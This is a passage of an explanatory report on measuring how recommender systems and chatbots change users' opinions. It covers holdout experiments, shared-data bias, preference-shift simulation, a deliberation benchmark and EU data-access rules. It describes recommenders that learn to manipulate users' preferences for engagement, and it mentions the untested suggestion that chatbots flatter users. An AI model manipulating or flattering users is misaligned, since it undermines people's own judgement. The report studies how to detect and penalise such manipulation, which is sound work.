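A holdout can still fail if people in it find a substitute for the recommender. If a newspaper withholds recommendations from some readers and they install a rival's app that has its own recommender, the experiment compares two recommenders instead of measuring the effect of having one. The newspaper also loses any revenue that recommendations would have earned from those readers.

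A random or chronological feed removes only the personalised ranking and keeps people on the platform, so it isolates the effect of the ranking from that of the platform. People on a chronological feed still see the accounts that the algorithm led them to follow. A random selection from the whole platform avoids that, but it still contains posts by people who have learned what the ranking favours. A random feed also influences opinions itself, as in Rossi and colleagues' model, where a balanced stream of articles pulls readers towards the middle. Few companies would offer a random feed to many people for long. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) rejects random recommendations as a general remedy because their quality would be unacceptable.

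### When the comparison group changes too

Suppose the app raises its readers' support by 10 points compared with a similar town that never had it. Readers talk to their neighbours, and 40% of the shift reaches people in the holdout. Their support rises by 4 points, so the experiment measures a shift of only 6. In general,

measured shift = true shift × (1 − share of the shift that reaches the comparison group)

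If recommendations raise users' support by 10 points and 40% of that shift spreads to the holdout group, the measured shift is only 6 points. A larger sample would only make the estimate of 6 more precise. If researchers knew that the share was 40%, they could divide 6 by 0.6 and recover the 10. But the same measurement would imply a true shift of 7.5 points if the share were 20%, and 15 if it were 60%. Contamination can also exaggerate an effect. If users' enthusiasm annoys their neighbours and lowers support in the holdout group by 4 points, the measured shift is 14.

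Researchers can measure the contamination by randomly choosing some towns to get no app. In the other towns, everyone can use the app except a random 10% of residents, the holdouts. Comparing the holdouts with people in the towns without the app measures the 4 points that spread through other people, and comparing users with people in those towns measures the full 10.

Comparing whole towns makes estimates much less precise, because people in the same town tend to have similar opinions. Suppose a study covers 20 towns with 500 people each, and 2% of the variation in opinion is between towns. By the standard formula, these 10,000 people provide about as much information as 10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.02), or roughly 910, people chosen independently.

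### Experimental arms that share training data

Two groups can also affect each other even if their members have no contact. When a company compares two recommenders, it usually retrains both on pooled data from all users. Each recommender then learns partly from responses to the other's recommendations. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

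Brennan and colleagues found signs that changing a recommender for some users can affect the others, in an experiment on a large system used by millions of people. Some countries received a version that promoted recently published items, while the others kept the existing one. Engagement with recent items also rose in the countries that kept the old version, and it rose more where people's earlier choices had overlapped with those in the treated countries. This was probably because the shared model had learned from the treated countries which new items were appealing. The evidence is a correlation between countries, which Brennan and colleagues do not regard as rigorous proof. In the worst cases in their simulations, the estimated rate at which users accepted a recommender's suggestions was nearly ten times the true rate.

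Li, Wang and Wang (2025) proved in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that, for a simple class of learning algorithms, the bias can make the worse recommender look better. Suppose readers click on cycling articles 6% of the time and on gardening articles 5% of the time. A "greedy" recommender always shows whichever subject has done better so far. After an unlucky start, it may show gardening forever and get 500 clicks per 10,000 views. A recommender that picks at random a tenth of the time soon finds that cycling does better, and then gets about 595. If the two share data, the greedy one learns this from the other's random picks without making any of its own, and gets about 600. If the company then adopts the greedy recommender alone, it no longer has the other's data to learn from.

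Companies already introduce new systems to users gradually, and Li and colleagues suggest using this rollout to check an experiment's conclusion. If overall results get worse as the apparent winner receives more users, the experiment has probably picked the wrong system.

A more direct remedy is to train each recommender only on its own users' data. Brennan and colleagues found that this reduces the bias but leaves each model with less data, which may harm one more than the other. Making the two groups the same size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis reduces that problem. Li and colleagues add that companies would have to train and store separate neural networks for each of the many experiments they run at once.

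Measuring how retraining affects opinions would still require separate data for each algorithm. According to Brennan and colleagues, an experiment should measure the feedback loop within each algorithm and suppress the loop between them. Assigning whole countries and separating their data would also limit how much friends in different groups influence each other, but there are few countries to assign. Each model would also train on less data, so it may influence people less than the full system would.

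### Simulating the baseline

A developer who has no holdout group can try to simulate one. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how to learn from past interactions how users' preferences change, and then predict how a new recommender would change them, before anyone uses it.

As in matrix factorization, lists of numbers describe users and items, and combining a user's list with an item's list gives the item's value to that user. The recommender shows a selection of items, and the user picks one. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, the researchers assume a formula in which users are more likely to pick items of higher value. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from the past selections she was shown and the items she picked. The formula converts this estimate into a prediction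 of her next pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the real picks.

To test a new recommender, the researchers run this process forward. The network estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender selects what to show her, and the formula generates her pick. The network adds that pick to the record and estimates her preferences again. Repeating this many times for many users shows how the population's preferences would drift.

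The simulation does not show whether a drift is bad. Carroll and colleagues therefore define "safe shifts", changes that they are willing to trust, and flag anything that departs from them. They could treat only the user's initial preferences as safe, or they could use "natural" shifts, the changes that would occur with a random recommender. Ideally, they would know how a user's preferences would develop if she could see and consider all the available content. A random selection is a rough substitute because it removes the recommender's control over what she sees.

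They measure the distance between induced and safe shifts by the items the user picks:

distance = sum over all steps of (item's value under induced preferences − item's value under safe preferences)

Suppose a reader picks three articles that are each worth 0.9 to her now but would have been worth 0.2 under her safe preferences, the ones she would have had after a random feed. The distance between her current and safe preferences is 3 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 2.1. A change in her tastes counts only if it affects the value of the articles she picks. The distance is negative if those articles would have been worth more to her under her safe preferences.

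During training, the recommender loses points for its distance from the initial preferences and for its distance from the natural ones. If each distance has a weight of one third, the objective simplifies to

⅓ × (value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under natural preferences)

The recommender does best when it chooses items that match the user's current preferences, her earlier preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with a random feed.

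Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could observe. They made users' choices more predictable in two regions of the preference range, so a recommender could earn more engagement by shifting users' preferences into those regions. The table shows average totals over ten-step interactions. Both training and scoring used the true rules for how the users change.

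| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender scored 35% lower on the sum of the three values than the unpenalized myopic one, which scored 40% lower than the penalized long-horizon one. The unpenalized long-horizon recommender would have won easily on engagement alone. The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, which is more than the "slight expense" the paper mentions. The penalized recommenders had an advantage because they were trained to raise the same sum that the researchers used to score them. The scores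 show that the penalty works as designed, but they are not independent evidence that users were better off.

The method also has to work when the developer has only the records. When the neural network replaced the true rules, the penalized long-horizon recommender still ranked above the unpenalized one. But the network overestimated the unpenalized recommender's sum as 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, so a developer who relied on the estimate would have underestimated the danger.

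Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may change in more complicated ways, for instance because people learn about the world. They also chose a setting that would reward manipulation. Their method needs a reasonable formula for users' choices.

The penalty also applies to harmless and even welcome changes, because no list of safe shifts will be complete. If a reader learns from the app that the council has halved its cost estimate and comes to support the lane, the method may penalize the app for informing her, since a random feed might never have shown her the news.

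Earlier recommenders may already have changed existing users' preferences, and a simulation that starts from their present preferences would miss that change. Carroll and colleagues propose using a person's later choices to infer her preferences when she joined the platform, then simulating a different recommender from that point. This could help estimate how one platform changed her preferences, but it would not remove the influence of feeds she used before joining.

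### Correcting the data

Krauth and colleagues' method, causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), corrects the bias in records that cover only what the recommender showed. It does not recover the unaffected baseline, although the paper's title refers to breaking feedback loops.

Suppose the newspaper app divides 200 readers into two equal groups. It shows an article about the lane to 80% of the group it expects to like it and to 20% of the other group. Of those who see the article, 70% in the first group and 30% in the second like it. The app records 56 likes from 80 people and 6 from 20, an approval rate of 62%. If everyone had seen the article, the rate would have been 50%.

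The app can use each reader's probability of being shown the article to give more weight to responses it was unlikely to collect. Dividing the likes by those probabilities gives 56/0.8 + 6/0.2 = 100 likes among 200 readers, which is the correct 50%.

Now suppose that a year of using the app raises approval in the first group from 70% to 80%. The same correction gives 55%. This is an accurate estimate of what readers think now, because the correction removes the bias in who saw the article, but it still includes the change that the app caused.

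Simple weighting fails when an item had no chance of appearing, for example because the system never shows anyone the same film twice. CAFL fills such gaps with responses from other times. To justify this, Krauth and colleagues assume that a person would respond to an item the same way whenever they saw it, which rules out shifts in opinion. They say that a model of changing preferences could replace this assumption, but a developer would then have to specify how preferences change, which Carroll and colleagues' network is meant to learn.

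CAFL improved predictions in simulations. In one with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, it cut the average squared error by 9% compared with using uncorrected data, and by 4% compared with the best earlier correction. It made users' recommendations less alike in a simulation built from film ratings, but more alike in another. In the second, training on randomly sampled data also made recommendations more alike than the ordinary feedback loop did, so the loop did not cause the similarity.

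### Deliberation as a yardstick

Comparing users with an unaffected population shows how much a system has changed users' opinions, but not whether the change was for the better. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares chatbots' influence with that of deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefings, discusses the issue in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the same survey again.

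Researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed one group of proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

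Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as it had in the polls. This pattern did not appear after the conversations about travel, so it did not arise merely from using a chatbot or answering the survey twice.

The six models did not differ significantly in how they changed opinions, but participants rated them very differently. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the others on most questions. A developer would therefore learn little about the chatbots' influence from such ratings. However, only about 43 people discussed each group of proposals with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

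Deliberation in the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the gap hardly changed after the chatbot conversations (+0.03). The spread of individual opinions grew by about 0.1 points after these conversations, whereas it had shrunk by 0.13 in the polls. The growth was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, though they did not test this.

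The main argument for using deliberation as a standard is that people can accept it without agreeing on the right answer. Supporters and opponents of a carbon tax may both think that hearing the other side and questioning experts is a fair way for people to change their minds. A deliberative poll also comes close to measuring what people think after informed reflection.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of experts and briefings is free of bias, and that the ideal itself comes from Western liberal democracy. Polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration and other subjects on which the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A chatbot with newer or better information might move people in the opposite direction from an old poll, and would score worse on the benchmark as a result.

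Correlation between a chatbot's shifts and those in the polls is also a weak test. Suppose deliberation raised support for one proposal by one point and lowered support for another by one point, while a chatbot raised support for them by three points and one point. Both of the chatbot's shifts are two points higher than deliberation's. If that gap held across many proposals, the shifts could correlate perfectly even though the chatbot pushed opinion on the second proposal the wrong way. A useful comparison would also need to check the size and direction of each shift.

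Hewitt and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to find differences that deserve investigation, and they do not want developers to train chatbots to match the polls. That use seems reasonable, but the benchmark cannot replace an unaffected baseline, because people come to a deliberative poll with opinions that years of feeds may already have influenced.

### What platforms disclose and what EU law allows

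Companies constantly run A/B tests, experiments that compare versions of a product, but no large platform appears to publish how the opinions of a long-term holdout differ from those of its other users. Bruns (2026) writes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a report on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, that researchers have asked for platforms' test data. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller considers these superficial so far. Researchers may therefore not know what to ask for.

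The EU's Digital Services Act imposes special duties on services that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. These services must assess their risks to elections and public debate, pay for independent audits, offer a recommender that is not based on profiling, and give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, as a search engine. The risk assessments and audits are public, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand.

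The feed without profiling does not by itself provide an unaffected group. People choose it themselves, so they may differ from other users, as the chronological users on X did. It could also rank posts by overall popularity, which depends on people whose feeds are personalised. The option may also be hard to find. The Irish Times' *Instagram and Facebook are being investigated over content recommender systems* (2026) reports that Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is examining whether Meta steers users away from it. Meta denies breaking the law.

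The Digital Services Act has separate rules for researchers' access to public and non-public data. Researchers who apply for public data must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data, and show that they need the data to study risks covered by the act, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). In March 2026, Bruns reported that X had rejected about three-quarters of these applications, while TikTok had approved about three-quarters.

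The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing such access. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes the changes the Commission accepted in July 2026, including free access and terms that allow eligible researchers to collect public data automatically. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that X has six months to make these changes, so the deadline falls in January 2027.

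Records from a holdout would be non-public data. To request such data, researchers must also be affiliated with a research institution and publish their results free of charge, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). A national regulator vets each application and can then require the platform to hand over the data. The application portal opened on 28 October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). Bruns reports that they had approved none by mid-September.

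The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that researchers filed on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused it in February 2026 because it failed on five of seven points, including proof of the researchers' status and data security. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the same regulator will decide most requests.

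Even a successful request would provide only data the platform already holds. The rules do not appear to require a company to create a holdout or survey its users. Regulators may press for more experiments in other ways. In November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's feed breaks the law by leading users into harmful "rabbit holes". Possible remedies include testing the algorithm regularly and giving more weight to users' explicit preferences, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*. But that case concerns mental health and body image, and such tests need not measure political opinions.

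Researchers could also run an experiment without waiting for a platform's records. The largest platforms must offer users in the EU a feed without profiling, so researchers could recruit volunteers there, randomly ask half of them to use that feed, and survey everyone for a year or more. To get close to an unaffected baseline, they would have to recruit people as they join a platform, before its recommender has influenced whom they follow.
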